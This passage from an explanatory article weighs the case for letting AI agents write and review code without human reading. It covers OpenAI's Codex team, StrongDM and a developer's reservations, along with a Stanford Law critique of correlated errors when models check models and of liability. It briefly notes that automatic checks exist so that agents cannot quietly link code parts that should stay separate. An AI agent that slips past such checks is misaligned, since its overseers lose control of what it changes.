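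Reading a million lines at 400 an hour takes 2,500 hours, close to the entire working time of three people over five months, so human review of everything was hardly an option. The team put its effort into automatic checks instead. Codex can start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate it through a browser, and read its logs and performance measurements. Other checks enforce which parts of the code may depend on which, so an agent can't quietly connect two parts that should stay separate.

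Lopopolo's main argument is that when agents are this productive, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewing a change costs $100 in staff time and that one change in 50 has a serious defect that the reviewer would catch. Review then costs $5,000 for each such defect, so it is worth paying for only if the average defect would do more than $5,000 of damage. The damage may well be smaller for an internal product still in testing, but it could be far larger for a bank or a hospital, however quickly an agent can write the correction. Lopopolo says the approach would be irresponsible where output is low, but the damage a failure would do seems at least as important as the volume of code.

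Corrections also took more time than the slogan suggests. The team used to spend every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up poor code, because Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code. Agents now search for poor code regularly and submit small fixes.

William Martin, an individual developer, makes the case with more reservations. In *Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026), he says it isn't safe to stop reading code, but he has decided to work as if he must because he has already accepted the speed of AI-written code. He writes the requirements, has several different models review the code, and then tries out the finished product himself. He also points out that much human review was about style and egos, which fits the finding that most review comments don't concern defects.

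Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) gives the strongest reply. If the same kind of model writes the code and judges it, both may miss the same thing. Two checks that each miss 20% of defects will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% if they miss exactly the same defects. Martin's mixture of models should help, but he acknowledges that they can all make the same mistake if the requirements are wrong.

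The article also raises legal problems. A customer who asks how the software was made would learn that agents wrote it, other agents tested it and the scores were high enough, but no auditing standard exists for judging that answer. It is also unclear who would be liable for an error that no person saw. The most serious problem it raises is that when such software fails, there may be nobody left who can understand why. Lopopolo concedes that OpenAI doesn't yet know whether a codebase built this way will stay coherent over several years.

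Neither company has published figures that would settle the argument, such as its defects or outages per change compared with those of a similar team that reviews its code. OpenAI reports hundreds of internal users and estimates that the work took a tenth of the usual time, but it sells Codex. StrongDM advises teams to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer, which Willison calculates is about $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, $1,000 a day would pay for ten hours of human reading, enough for 2,000 to 4,000 lines, although the AI spending also covers writing and testing.

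StrongDM has at least released one of its products, a database of about 32,000 lines, so outsiders can look for defects its method missed. The closest thing to outcome data comes from the company where AI took over much of the reviewing without a visible collapse in quality. But people there still reviewed most changes, and presumably chose which ones to leave to AI.
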